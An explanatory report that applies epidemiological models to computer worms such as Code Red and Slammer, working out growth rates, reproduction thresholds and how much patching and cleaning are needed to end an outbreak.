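# Epidemic models of self-propagating malware and when patching alone ends an outbreak

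## Worms, patches and the epidemic growth curve

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without any action by users. It enters through a vulnerability, a flaw or bad setting that lets a program take control of a computer, and then looks for other computers with the same vulnerability. Patching closes the vulnerability, usually with a software update. Because every infected computer can infect others, a worm outbreak grows much as an epidemic does and can be described with equations that epidemiologists wrote for infectious disease. Researchers use these equations to work out, among other things, whether patching alone will end an outbreak, without arrests or seizure of the attacker's servers.

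In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox PARC used the word "worm" for harmless programs that did maintenance work on a local network. They took it from the "tapeworm" program in a science fiction novel by John Brunner, as Moore, Shannon and colleagues recount in *Internet Quarantine*. The Internet worm of 1988 was the first well-known program to spread across a network through security holes, and it infected several thousand computers. A virus in the narrower sense needs a person's help to spread, such as someone running an infected file. A worm doesn't have to wait for a person, so it can spread many orders of magnitude faster than a virus, but people repair computers no faster than before.

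Patching is also different from cleaning, which means removing the worm from an infected computer. Code Red, the July 2001 worm on which researchers based most of the early models, was stored only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it but left the vulnerability open. *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown's study of the outbreak, reports that on July 19 so many infected machines were probing the Internet that the worm infected many computers while their owners were still installing the patch.

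### Where the models came from

Kephart, White and Chess at IBM published the first series of epidemic models for computer viruses between 1991 and 1993. Viruses then travelled mostly on floppy disks, which people swapped within small circles, so the IBM group modelled a network in which each computer has contact with only a few others. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, review this work and highlight its finding that a sparser network of contacts slows the spread and makes it more likely that no epidemic occurs. This fitted IBM's observations, reported in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), that viruses spread more slowly than exponentially and that only a small fraction of known viruses ever turned up in real incidents.

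Each machine infected with Code Red generated random Internet addresses and tried to infect whatever it found there. Roessler (2001) explained in *Code Red, Virus Growth, and some misunderstandings*, a post to a security mailing list, that every vulnerable web server could therefore infect every other one directly, regardless of how the network was physically connected. Epidemiologists call such a population well mixed. That assumption is crude for human diseases, since people mostly infect their families and colleagues, but nearly exact for a worm that picks addresses at random. It no longer holds when a worm targets nearby addresses more often. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same vulnerability in August 2001, sent only one probe in eight to a fully random address.

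Stuart Staniford, who ran a small security company, fitted the well-mixed model to Code Red less than eight hours after the worm stopped spreading. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, an email to the same mailing list, called the result "late night, hasty math". The version that analysts had taken apart the week before had a bug that made every copy try the same addresses in the same order. Extra copies therefore found almost nothing new, and the number of infections could only grow in a straight line. The counts of July 19 grew far too steeply for that, so Staniford concluded that someone had released a corrected version that morning. Analysts who disassembled the new worm later confirmed this. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) published the full model in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*.

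### The susceptible-infected equation

The vulnerable pool is the N computers that the worm can reach and infect. Let a be the share of the pool infected at time t. The spread rate K is the number of new infections that one infected computer causes per hour while the rest of the pool is still uninfected. The model's assumptions are that N stays fixed, that K is the same for every computer, and that infected computers choose their targets at random and stay infected.

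There are Na infected computers. In a short time dt each of them would infect K dt others if everyone else were still open to infection. But a share a of the pool already has the worm, and a probe that lands there achieves nothing, so each infected computer causes only K(1 − a) dt new infections. The number of new infections is therefore

N da = Na · K(1 − a) dt

and dividing both sides by N dt gives the susceptible-infected (SI) equation:

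da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

Its solution is the logistic curve,

a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the pool is infected.

Early on, a is tiny, so 1 − a is nearly 1 and the equation reduces to da/dt = Ka, which is exponential growth. The number of infected computers doubles every (ln 2)/K hours. With K = 1.8, Staniford's value for Code Red, that is 23 minutes, or a sixfold increase every hour. Growth slows as more probes hit computers that already have the worm. New infections per hour peak at KN/4, when half the pool is infected, and then fall. In the last phase, saturation, the worm spreads slowly because few uninfected computers remain. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 99% of the pool takes as long as going from 1% to 50%, which is about two and a half hours when K is 1.8.

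All of this is visible in the data Staniford used. Ken Eichmann of the Chemical Abstracts Service had counted the probes that reached his organisation's network each hour. Before the worm began spreading rapidly, the network received about 13,500 probes an hour. Subtracting that background leaves roughly the worm's traffic.

| Hour of July 19 (local) | Probes counted | Above background | Growth on the previous hour |
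|---|---|---|---|
| 09 | 16,819 | 3,300 | |
| 10 | 36,589 | 23,100 | × 7.0 |
| 11 | 116,083 | 102,600 | × 4.4 |
| 12 | 295,348 | 281,800 | × 2.7 |
| 13 | 466,542 | 453,000 | × 1.6 |
| 14 | 520,973 | 507,500 | × 1.1 |
| 15 | 513,513 | 500,000 | × 1.0 |

The equation describes the average outbreak, and a real one can run ahead of it by chance. Moore and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated 100 outbreaks of worms like Code Red. After four hours the worms had infected 55% of the pool on average, and at most 80% in 95 of the 100 outbreaks. A few lucky hits in the first minutes move the whole curve earlier without making it steeper. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, found almost no difference between 100 simulation runs, probably because they started with ten infected computers and spaced each one's early infection attempts evenly, which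 removes much of the luck.

The SIR and SIS models extend the SI model by letting infected computers recover. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered), a recovered computer can never catch the worm again. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), it becomes susceptible again immediately, as when someone restarts a computer without patching it.

### Code Red in July 2001

On June 18, 2001, the security company eEye published the flaw in Microsoft's IIS web server that Code Red would exploit. Microsoft released a patch on June 26. The corrected version of Code Red began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on July 19, 23 days after the patch, and infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. At its peak, it infected about 2,000 new computers a minute. The SI equation predicts this peak reasonably well. With N = 360,000 and K between 1.6 and 1.8 per hour, the predicted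 peak, KN/4, is between 2,400 and 2,700 a minute.

Because nobody could inspect the infected computers one by one, Moore and colleagues monitored three blocks of unused addresses, one with 1/256 of all Internet addresses (a "/8" in network notation) and two with 1/65,536 each ("/16"). No computers used these addresses, so most of the traffic they received came from programs trying addresses blindly. The researchers counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two connection requests to web servers that did not exist.

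With this method, a larger block reveals new infections sooner. An infected machine sent out roughly 11 probes a second, so it hit the large block every 23 seconds on average, and the researchers noticed a new infection almost at once. The same machine would have taken about an hour and forty minutes to hit a block covering 1/65,536 of the address space. Staniford and colleagues had data from only a small network, so they fitted the total number of probes, which rises in step with the number of infected machines, rather than the number of distinct senders, which lags behind. Roessler concluded that one small network is enough to measure K, even without knowing N.

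The count is incomplete because at 16:30 UTC, close to the peak, a filter on a campus router cut off the traffic to the large block, and from then on the researchers had only sampled records. They do not know how long the rate of 2,000 a minute lasted, and they treat their running total as a lower bound. The count can also include the same computer several times, because many Internet providers give a customer a new address at each connection. In the first half of August the researchers saw two million infected addresses, but never more than 143,000 active within the same ten minutes. They consider address counts unreliable beyond 24 hours, so the July 19 figure is still usable.

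### Where K comes from

Fitting a curve gives K after the fact. For a worm that probes at random one can also calculate K from the way the worm works. The Internet of 2001 had 2^32 possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. If N of them belong to vulnerable computers, a random probe finds one with probability N/2^32. An infected computer that sends r probes an hour therefore finds

K = rN / 2^32

vulnerable computers an hour at the start of the outbreak. (Moore and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, write β for this quantity. Others use β for the rate between one particular pair of computers, and then K = βN.)

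Staniford and colleagues note that the speed of the outbreak depends only on K and not on the number of machines. That is right for a given K, but in the formula K is itself proportional to N. Halving N doubles the time each infected computer takes to find its next victim. Patching slows a worm by reducing N and therefore K, which is how Staniford and colleagues explained why the same worm code spread with a K of only 0.7 when it reactivated on August 1.

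On July 19, each infected computer sent 11 probes a second, or 39,600 an hour, and about 360,000 computers were vulnerable. Roughly one probe in 11,900 reached a vulnerable computer, so K should be about 3.3 new infections an hour. The fitted values are much lower. Staniford and colleagues got 1.8 from the probe counts, and Moore and colleagues got 1.6 from the infected addresses they had logged. Serazzi and Zanero give a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which would put K as low as 1.1.

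So the worm spread at about half the calculated speed, or less. None of these studies compares the two numbers, but they contain several possible reasons for the difference.

The most convincing explanation is the time the worm spends waiting for replies. Zou and colleagues note that Code Red ran 99 probing threads (parallel strands of the program) and that each waited up to 21 seconds for an answer before giving up on an address. Most random addresses never answer. If every thread waited the full time, one computer would try only 99/21, or 4.7, new addresses a second, and K would be 1.4. Some addresses refuse the connection quickly, which frees the thread sooner, so the true value should lie between 1.4 and 3.3. The measured 11 probes a second may also include repeats, since a computer normally resends an unanswered connection request. A monitor that counts packets would then count one address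 two or three times. This is a guess, but it would account for most of the gap.

Zou and colleagues stress congestion and human countermeasures. Code Red's traffic overloaded some routers and made others restart, and during the day people filtered, patched or disconnected their machines. Both effects surely slowed the worm, but they built up as the outbreak grew. K describes the beginning of the outbreak, when the worm produced little traffic and few people knew about it. These effects therefore explain the slower growth later in the curve better than they explain a low K.

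The value of N is also in doubt. Moore and colleagues found that many infected machines were office desktops whose users switched them off in the evening and probably did not know that the machines were running a web server. That would mean fewer than 360,000 vulnerable computers were online at any one moment, and K was proportionally lower. But 360,000 could equally be too low, because it counts only the computers that the worm found. If it missed many, the real pool was larger and the gap is wider than it looks.

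*On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2006) models Code Red with 358 probes a minute, about six a second. With that rate and N = 360,000, the formula gives a K of 1.80, which matches Staniford's fit exactly and appears to close the gap. But the probe rate looks as if it was calculated backwards from the fit, in which case the match is not independent evidence.

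### What the equation leaves out

Researchers disagree about how much of the vulnerable pool Code Red had infected by the evening of July 19. Staniford and colleagues took the plateau in probe counts to mean that the worm had found nearly every vulnerable server. Zou and colleagues, whose model includes people patching and cleaning servers during the outbreak, estimated the infected share at only about 60% at 19:00 UTC. Their model has support on one point, because the hourly number of probes fell between 20:00 UTC and midnight and the SI equation cannot produce any decline.

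Ka(1 − a) is positive whenever a lies between 0 and 1, so the infected share can only rise. It stays constant only when no computers are infected or all of them are, and a single infected computer is enough to move the pool from the first state to the second. A smaller K delays full infection but doesn't prevent it. Even a worm that finds one new victim a year would eventually infect every computer in the pool, as Code Red would have, because in this model no computer ever stops spreading the worm.

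Code Red went quiet at midnight UTC only because its author had written a date check into the program. But some infected computers had wrong clocks and continued probing, and Staniford and colleagues believe these machines kept the worm alive until August 1, when the date check allowed it to spread again.

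## The threshold below which an outbreak dies out

In the SI equation, an infected computer spreads the worm forever. In practice, owners eventually clean, disconnect or throw away their infected computers. Let γ (gamma) be the removal rate, the rate at which infected computers stop spreading the worm. If an infected computer has the same chance of removal in every hour, its infection lasts 1/γ hours on average, so a γ of 1/24 per hour means an average of one day.

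Once people patch and clean, some computers are neither infected nor open to infection. Let s be the share of the original pool that is still open, and let a again be the share that is infected. At the start, one infected computer causes K new infections an hour. When only a share s is still open, it causes Ks. Subtracting the removals gives

da/dt = Ksa − γa = (Ks − γ)a

The number of infected computers grows while Ks is greater than γ and falls once Ks is less than γ. Another way to write the condition is with the reproduction number R, the average number of computers that one infected computer infects before its removal. It causes Ks infections an hour for 1/γ hours, so

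R = Ks/γ

and the threshold is R = 1.

Kermack and McKendrick derived this condition for human disease in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927). They showed that an epidemic can end without running out of victims or the germ growing weaker, which were the usual explanations at the time. Below the threshold, a sick person is more likely to recover or die than to infect someone else, so the epidemic shrinks even though many people could still catch the disease.

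Ronald Ross's model of malaria showed that the disease would die out if the mosquito population was pushed below a critical level. As Brauer (2017) recounts in *Mathematical epidemiology*, most people had believed that malaria would persist as long as there were any mosquitoes. Similarly, people can end a worm outbreak without patching every computer.

A threshold exists even when the removal rate isn't constant. Kermack and McKendrick also treated the general case, in which a patient's chances of recovering and of infecting others change during the illness. The threshold then depends on how many people a patient infects over the whole illness. Zou and colleagues add that, if nobody connects new vulnerable computers, the number a worm can still infect can only fall. Once R has fallen below 1, it therefore stays there, provided that the worm doesn't speed up and owners don't clean their computers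 more slowly.

### A halt, a decline and extinction

People may call an outbreak "over" in three very different situations: when the number of infected computers has stopped growing, is falling, or has reached zero.

When growth stops, the worm may still be running on hundreds of thousands of computers. A falling number of infected computers means that R is below 1, but the worm continues to infect new ones. Suppose that 10,000 computers are infected and R stays at 0.9. They will infect 9,000 others, which will infect 8,100, and so on. These new infections add up to 90,000, nine times the number of computers infected when the worm crossed the threshold.

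An outbreak is extinct when no infected computer remains. Extinction matters because a single surviving copy can start a new outbreak if R rises above 1 again, for instance when people connect a batch of unpatched computers. While R stays below 1, a surviving or reintroduced copy does little harm. At R = 0.9, it leads to an outbreak of ten computers on average, including the one it started on.

### What patching and cleaning do separately

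| Measure | Uninfected computers | Infected computers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | stay open | keep spreading the worm | the worm infects the whole pool |
| Patching uninfected computers only | closed | keep spreading the worm | growth stops, but the number never falls |
| Cleaning without patching | stay open | open again after cleaning | the worm settles at a share of 1 − γ/K, if K is greater than γ |
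| Cleaning and patching infected computers only | stay open | closed after cleaning | extinction, but a fast worm infects almost every computer first |
| Patching uninfected computers, cleaning and patching infected ones | closed | closed after cleaning | extinction after a smaller outbreak |

If people only patch uninfected computers, γ is zero and the equation becomes da/dt = Ksa, so the number of infected computers never falls. Patching still limits how many computers get infected, and earlier patching lowers that limit. But the infected computers keep probing, and any vulnerable computer that connects later will catch the worm.

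Cleaning without patching gives the SIS model, because a cleaned computer is immediately open again. The open share is then simply 1 − a, and the equation is

da/dt = Ka(1 − a) − γa

New infections and removals balance when 1 − a = γ/K, so the infected share settles at 1 − γ/K. For Code Red, K is 1.8 an hour. If owners restart each infected computer once a day on average but never patch, γ/K is 0.023 and the infected share settles at 97.7%. A mass restart hardly helps if it misses a few computers. Märtens, Asghari and colleagues give Kephart and White's solution to this equation in *A Time-dependent SIS-model for Long-term Computer Worm Evolution*. According to that solution, if a mass restart missed 360 of 360,000 computers, the worm would infect half the pool again in just under four hours.

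Researchers disagree about whether the SIS model suits worms. Zou and colleagues reject it for a single worm because a cleaned or patched computer is likely to be immune afterwards. Märtens and colleagues, who studied a worm over six years, keep it because companies routinely restore computers from old system images or roll them back to an earlier state, which brings the vulnerability back. Both arguments are reasonable, since few people restore old images during a one-day outbreak but many do over several years.

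Most real cases lie between the two. If infections last a day and owners patch only one in ten of the computers they clean, the worm soon reinfects the other nine, so nine-tenths of the cleaning work is wasted. The number of infected computers then falls by roughly 10% a day. It would fall by 63% a day if no cleaned computer were reinfected. At the slower rate, an outbreak of 350,000 infected computers would take about four months to shrink to one. The worm still dies out because the number of unpatched computers can only shrink.

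If owners patch each infected computer when they clean it but leave uninfected ones unpatched, the outbreak follows the classical SIR model. Kermack and McKendrick found that if the number of susceptible people starts slightly above the threshold, an epidemic reduces it to about the same distance below. For example, if the threshold is 8,300 susceptible computers and the outbreak starts with 9,000, the worm infects about 1,400 and leaves about 7,600 uninfected. The number falls below the threshold because many computers are still infected when the outbreak peaks, and they keep infecting others as the outbreak declines.

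Kermack and McKendrick also proved that an epidemic never infects every susceptible person. For a worm as fast as Code Red, with K = 1.8 and infections that last a day, R starts at 43. By their formula for the final size, the share of computers that escape infection is then e^(−43), which is effectively none in a pool of 360,000. If people patch only the computers they clean, a fast worm's outbreak does end, but only after the worm has infected practically the whole pool.

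### How much of the pool people must close

To bring the worm below the threshold, people must reduce the open share s to less than γ/K. They therefore have to close more than

1 − γ/K

of the original pool. Epidemiologists write this as 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀, the basic reproduction number, is the value of R while everyone is still susceptible. A theorem in *The relationships between message passing, pairwise, Kermack–McKendrick and stochastic SIR epidemic models* confirms that a major outbreak is impossible if every individual has at least this probability of vaccination, independently of the others, and very few are infected at the start.

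The minimum fraction of computers that must be patched, 1 − γ/K, equals the fraction that stays infected in the SIS model without patching. In both cases, the number of infected computers holds steady when exactly γ/K of the pool is open to infection. Without patches, infected computers make up the rest of the pool, and patched computers must make up at least that share for the worm to decline.

For Code Red, with K = 1.8 an hour and a pool of 360,000, the numbers are as follows.

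| Mean duration of an infection | R with the whole pool open | Share that people must close | Computers that may stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.9 | none | 360,000 |
| 1 hour | 1.8 | 44.4% | 200,000 |
| 1 day | 43 | 97.7% | 8,300 |
| 10 days | 432 | 99.8% | 830 |
| 30 days | 1,296 | 99.9% | 280 |

If infections last less than 33 minutes on average, the worm cannot spread even when no computers are patched. But owners don't notice and clean an infected computer that quickly. If they take days, which is more realistic, they have to patch nearly every computer, from 97.7% when cleaning takes one day to 99.8% when it takes ten. Cleaning twice as fast doubles the number of computers that can stay unpatched, so cutting the time from ten days to one raises their share about tenfold, from 0.2% to 2.3%.

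Estimates of K for Code Red range from 1.1 to 3.3 an hour. If infections last one day, the share of vulnerable computers that must be patched rises only from 96.2% to 98.7% across that range, but the number that can stay unpatched falls from about 13,600 to 4,500.

Because K is proportional to the size of the pool, the threshold is a fixed number of open computers. A worm with the same probing speed and removal rate declines when fewer than 8,300 computers are open, whether the original pool had 360,000 or 36 million. In the larger pool, people would have to close 99.98% of the computers to get below that number. Kermack and McKendrick similarly expressed their threshold as a population density.

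A computer can be closed to a worm without a software update. Serazzi and Zanero note that a firewall, or switching off the web server, protected a computer from Code Red as completely as the patch did. The calculation assumes that the worm is equally likely to reach every open computer, which is not true on networks where some computers have far more contacts than others.

### New unpatched computers

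So far the pool could only shrink, but people also buy computers with outdated software, reinstall old systems and connect machines that have been in storage. Suppose that b new unpatched computers join the pool each day and that owners patch uninfected computers at a rate μ, so a new computer stays unpatched for 1/μ days on average.

Without the worm, the number of open computers would settle at b/μ, where arrivals and patches balance. The worm can survive if this is above the threshold of γN/K open computers, that is, if

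b/μ > γN/K

When it survives, it holds the number of open computers at the threshold, because it grows when there are more and declines when there are fewer. Owners then patch μγN/K of them a day. The worm infects all the other new arrivals, and each stays infected for 1/γ days, so the number of infected computers is

I = b/γ − μN/K

If each Code Red infection lasts one day, the threshold is 8,300 vulnerable computers. If owners take 30 days on average to patch a new computer, the worm survives when more than about 280 unpatched computers arrive each day. With 500 arrivals a day, owners patch about 280 before the worm reaches them and it infects the other 220. Because each infection lasts a day, about 220 computers are infected at any moment. If owners took three days on average to patch, the worm would need about 2,800 arrivals a day to survive.

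If nobody patches uninfected computers, μ is zero and any steady inflow can sustain the worm. But a slow inflow would support so few infected computers that the worm would soon die out by chance. If b/γ is three or four, for example, the owners might happen to clean all the infected computers on the same day.

According to Brauer, the threshold determines whether a disease causes an epidemic when there are no new susceptible people, and whether it disappears or is always present when there is a steady flow of them. Kermack and McKendrick warned that if a population keeps growing above the threshold, the longer the next epidemic is delayed, the worse it will be. Likewise, all the unpatched computers that accumulate during a worm's long absence would be exposed when it reappears. Newly discovered vulnerabilities would also make more computers susceptible, but only to a worm that can use them.

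### How long extinction takes

If R stays constant below 1, the number of infected computers falls exponentially. Starting from I infected computers, after time t there are

I · e^(−(γ − Ks)t)

and this reaches one computer when

t = ln(I)/(γ − Ks)

The wait grows with the logarithm of the outbreak's size, so having a hundred times as many infected computers adds only 4.6/(γ − Ks) to it. The distance from the threshold matters far more, because the denominator, γ − Ks, approaches zero as R approaches 1.

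This formula treats the decline as smooth down to the last computer. Brightwell, House and Luczak (2013), in *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic*, worked out what happens when infections and recoveries occur at random. If the infected computers are only a small part of the pool, their result for the average time to extinction is approximately

[ln(I(1 − R)) + 0.58]/(γ − Ks)

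The next table compares the two formulas for 10,000 infected computers and infections that last a day on average. If infections last ten days on average, every time in the table is ten times as long.

| R | Smooth decline | With random infections and removals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 days | 10 days |
| 0.5 | 18 days | 18 days |
| 0.9 | 92 days | 75 days |
| 0.99 | 921 days | 518 days |

Close to the threshold, the simple formula overestimates how long an outbreak takes to die out. Once the number of infected computers has fallen to around 1/(1 − R), which is ten at R = 0.9, chance affects it more than the downward trend does. The number fluctuates and often reaches zero earlier than it would on the smooth curve.

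Chance also makes the end hard to predict. At R = 0.9, according to the formula for the full distribution, nine in ten outbreaks end between 58 and 99 days. Brightwell and colleagues compared their results with the final stages of Ebola in Sierra Leone, smallpox and polio, and found that smooth curves fitted the last cases poorly. They call this tentative support for their theory. Because of this randomness, an observer who sees only a handful of infected computers for a few weeks can infer little about whether a worm outbreak is about to end.

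Exactly at the threshold, extinction takes far longer than below it. In an SIS model with a pool of 360,000 that starts with a large outbreak, extinction takes on average about 1,200 times the duration of an infection, or more than three years if infections last a day. Above the threshold, the time grows exponentially with the size of the pool, so doubling the pool roughly squares the time. An infection at the SIS level of 1 − γ/K therefore dies out eventually, but only after longer than a human lifetime.

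All these times hold only if R stays constant. When there is no inflow and owners patch the computers they clean, the worm gradually runs out of vulnerable computers, so R falls further and the worm dies out sooner. But it cannot die out much sooner than ln(I)/γ, because owners still have to clean the computers already infected, even when no more can be infected.

### Counting probes instead of hours

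*Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) derives the threshold differently, using a branching process. This model, which mathematicians also use for family trees, tracks an outbreak by generation instead of by time. Computers that the attacker infects directly are generation zero, the computers those infect are generation one, and so on.

Suppose that every copy of a worm makes M probes at random addresses before its removal. As in the formula for K, each probe finds a vulnerable computer with probability N/2^32, so a copy has on average

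M · N/2^32

The computers that an infected machine infects directly are its "offspring". While nearly all vulnerable computers are still uninfected, the average number of offspring is R. By a standard theorem, the outbreak dies out with certainty if and only if this average is at most one. For a worm that probes random addresses among the 2^32 possible, with N vulnerable computers, the average reaches one when each infected machine sends 2^32/N probes in total. For Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable computers, this threshold is about 11,930 probes. For Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, Sellke and colleagues assume 120,000 vulnerable computers and get 35,791.

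The condition depends on how many probes a copy makes before it is removed, not on how fast it makes them. At six probes a second, the rate that Sellke and colleagues use for Code Red, a copy reaches the limit in the coverage table, 11,930 probes, in 33 minutes. A stealthy worm that sends one probe a minute takes more than eight days to reach that limit, so the infected machine's owner has eight days to remove the worm. If the owner takes longer than that, the slow worm spreads too.

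Sellke and colleagues used the result to propose a defence that doesn't require anyone to recognise the worm. It would limit how many different addresses a computer may contact over a period of weeks, and take any computer that reaches the limit offline for a thorough check. The limit would rarely affect normal users. In a 30-day record of traffic from 1,645 computers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 97% had contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest had contacted about 4,000.

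If each computer infected with Code Red can send at most 10,000 probes, R is about 0.83. In theory, an outbreak that starts with ten infected computers then reaches 58 in total on average, with 95% of outbreaks staying below 150 and 99% below 360. The results of 1,000 simulations closely matched these predictions. One simulated outbreak reached about 300 computers, even though no more than 30 were ever active at the same time. With a limit of 5,000 probes, 95% of outbreaks would stay within 27 computers.

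These results hold for worms that choose addresses completely at random, and Sellke and colleagues concede that the limit may work well only if every computer applies it. Unlike a patch, which lowers R permanently, a limit on probes leaves the vulnerability open and keeps R below 1 only while it is in force.

### Why some outbreaks die by chance

R is an average, so an outbreak that starts with one infected computer can end by chance even when R is above 1. For example, the owner may restart that computer before the worm infects another.

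The probability is easy to work out if every infected computer has a constant chance of removal. Call q the probability that an outbreak from one infected computer dies out early. For that computer, either of two things can happen next. It infects another computer, with probability R/(R + 1), or its owner removes the worm, with probability 1/(R + 1). After an infection there are two infected computers, and both of their family trees have to die out, which has probability q². So

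q = [R/(R + 1)] · q² + 1/(R + 1)

The equation for q, the probability that an outbreak starting from one infected computer dies out, has two solutions, q = 1 and q = 1/R. If R is below 1, 1/R is greater than 1 and can't be a probability, so extinction is certain. If R is above 1, q is 1/R. An outbreak that starts with I infected computers then dies out with probability (1/R)^I, because the chain of infections from each computer must end. *Quantum-Like Approaches Unveil the Intrinsic Limits of Predictability in Compartmental Models* traces this result to a 1955 paper by Whittle.

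At R = 2, an outbreak that starts from a single computer has a 50% chance of dying out. If it starts from ten computers, the chance is about one in a thousand. If each Code Red infection lasted one day, R would start at 43, and an outbreak from a single computer would die out only 2.3% of the time.

The chance that an outbreak dies out also depends on how much infections vary in duration. If every copy makes the same number of probes, as in the model of Sellke and colleagues, the chance at R = 2 falls from 50% to 20%. When durations vary, many infections end quickly without causing others, while a few long ones cause most of the spread. Even with the same average, the first infection is then more likely to be a short one.

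Zou and colleagues observe that most new worms and viruses disappear without infecting many computers, and they credit human countermeasures. But a worm with an R only slightly above 1 could also die out early by chance. One failed release therefore does not prove that the worm is below the threshold, and a second release of the same worm might succeed.

### Whether patching is enough against a fixed worm

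A fixed worm can exploit only the vulnerabilities its author chose before releasing it. If owners patch every infected computer when they clean it, and nobody adds unpatched computers to the pool, the worm can infect each computer at most once, so a pool of N computers allows at most N infections. If every infection eventually ends, the worm must die out, however fast it spreads and even if its author is never caught.

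Patching is enough to end an outbreak of a worm that doesn't change, provided that the pool of vulnerable computers only shrinks and people also clean or retire the infected ones. Patching uninfected computers early makes the outbreak smaller, but it doesn't shorten existing infections.

An outbreak below the threshold can still last a very long time. Suppose that people patch every uninfected computer but clean none of the 360,000 infected ones, and that the worm disappears only as owners scrap their computers, after five years on average. The formula ln(I)/γ then gives ln(360,000) × 5, or about 64 years. That is surely too long, because the model gives an old computer the same chance of surviving another year as a new one, while real hardware wears out. Although the average duration of an infection determines whether the outbreak shrinks, when it ends depends on the longest infections.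 If owners scrapped every computer within ten years, the worm would be gone by then.

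## Patching while the worm is still spreading

Once a worm is loose, patching becomes a race, and the SI curve gives the time available. In the logistic solution, a/(1 − a) = e^(K(t − T)), where T is the moment at which half the pool is infected. If a single computer is infected at the start, the left side is about 1/N at t = 0, so

T = ln(N)/K

For Code Red, with N = 360,000 and K = 1.8 per hour, T is 7.1 hours. The real worm began to spread at about 10:00 UTC and the rate of new infections peaked around 16:30, so the estimate is roughly right. Shakkottai and Srikant, in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, call a scheme "practically useless" against such a worm if it doesn't reach most computers within seven hours.

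Patching half the pool before the release would have halved both K and N and raised T to more than 13 hours. Doing the same during the outbreak achieves much less, because most of the growth may already have happened.

### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from probing the monitored networks.

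A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means K was about 4.9 a minute. (The study's rate of 7 a minute is the number of doublings in a minute.) With N = 74,856, half the pool is infected after 2.3 minutes. This fits the measurements, in which Slammer's total probing rate reached its maximum of more than 55 million probes a second in under three minutes. The worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

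Slammer was so much faster than Code Red because it didn't wait for replies. It fitted into a single small packet, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its Internet connection allowed. Early in the outbreak, infected computers averaged about 4,000 probes a second, and the fastest one observed sent 26,000. Putting 4,000 probes a second into the formula K = rN/2^32 gives a growth rate of 4.2 a minute, close to the measured 4.9, and an undercount of vulnerable computers would explain the difference. For Code Red, the same formula gave almost twice the fitted value. The closer match for Slammer supports the idea that waiting for replies slowed Code Red.

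Slammer's speed soon limited its own spread. At 4,000 probes a second each, 75,000 computers would have sent 300 million a second, but the networks carried less than a fifth of that because copies of the worm shared the same connections and some networks failed under the load. The SI curve fits the early data very well until the probing rate abruptly levels off. By then the worm had so many copies that congestion could only delay the last infections by minutes.

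Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognise and had little legitimate use. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) conclude in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that this reduced the load on networks but did nothing to limit the spread, since the worm had infected almost all the vulnerable computers long before the first filters were in place. They also point out that fast worms make small pools of vulnerable computers worth attacking, because a worm that probed as fast as Slammer could infect a pool of 20,000 in under an hour.

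David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software found the flaw that Slammer exploited in July 2002, and Microsoft released a patch before anyone published the details. As Bassill also notes in *SQL Slammer*, the patch had been available for six months when the worm appeared. Patching during those months could have stopped Slammer, but it could not have done so in the ten minutes after the worm's release.

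### How quickly owners would have to react

Suppose that owners start patching uninfected computers as soon as the first one is infected, and that each takes 1/μ hours on average. The open share then falls at least as fast as e^(−μt), and the worm's growth rate is at most Ke^(−μt). Adding up this growth over all future time gives K/μ, so one infected computer can lead to no more than

e^(K/μ)

infected computers, even if nobody cleans any of them.

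To keep Code Red below 1% of the computers vulnerable to it, or 3,600 computers, K/μ must be at most 8.2, which would require owners to patch within 4.5 hours on average. For Slammer, the same 1% limit would require them to patch within about 80 seconds.

Any delay in noticing the worm makes this much harder. After four hours without countermeasures, Code Red would already have infected about 1,300 computers. To stay below 3,600, owners would then have to patch within 33 minutes on average.

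### The two-factor model

People patch more as news of a worm spreads, rather than at a constant rate from the first infection. Zou and colleagues included this in a model of Code Red, along with a spread rate that falls as the worm congests the network. They call it the two-factor model, after human countermeasures and congestion.

The model divides the N computers into four groups. S are still vulnerable, I are infected and spreading the worm, Q were protected before the worm reached them, and D were infected but have since been cleaned, patched or cut off. Zou and colleagues call the last group R, but this report uses R for the reproduction number. The number of computers ever infected is J = I + D.

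Protection of uninfected computers follows

dQ/dt = μSJ

At first J, the number of computers ever infected, is tiny, so hardly anyone knows about the worm or patches against it. Each uninfected computer's chance of being patched then rises in proportion to J, so awareness spreads like an epidemic too.

Infected computers leave the outbreak at a constant rate, as in the SIR model:

dD/dt = γI

The rate of infection between any two computers falls with congestion:

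β = β₀(1 − I/N)^η

Here β₀ is the rate in an uncongested network, and η (eta) sets how strongly congestion slows the worm. At η = 0, congestion has no effect.

The open computers lose members both to the worm and to patching, and the infected ones gain from the first of these flows:

dS/dt = −βSI − μSJ

dI/dt = βSI − γI = (βS − γ)I

The threshold is the same as before, βS = γ, but congestion can now push the worm below it as well.

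Zou and colleagues set N to one million, with one computer infected at the start. In their time units, K = β₀N is 0.8, γ is 0.05, μN is 0.06 and η is 3, so R starts at 16. The number of infected computers peaks at t = 29, when about 60% of the pool has been infected at some point. In the SI model, nearly the whole pool is infected by then.

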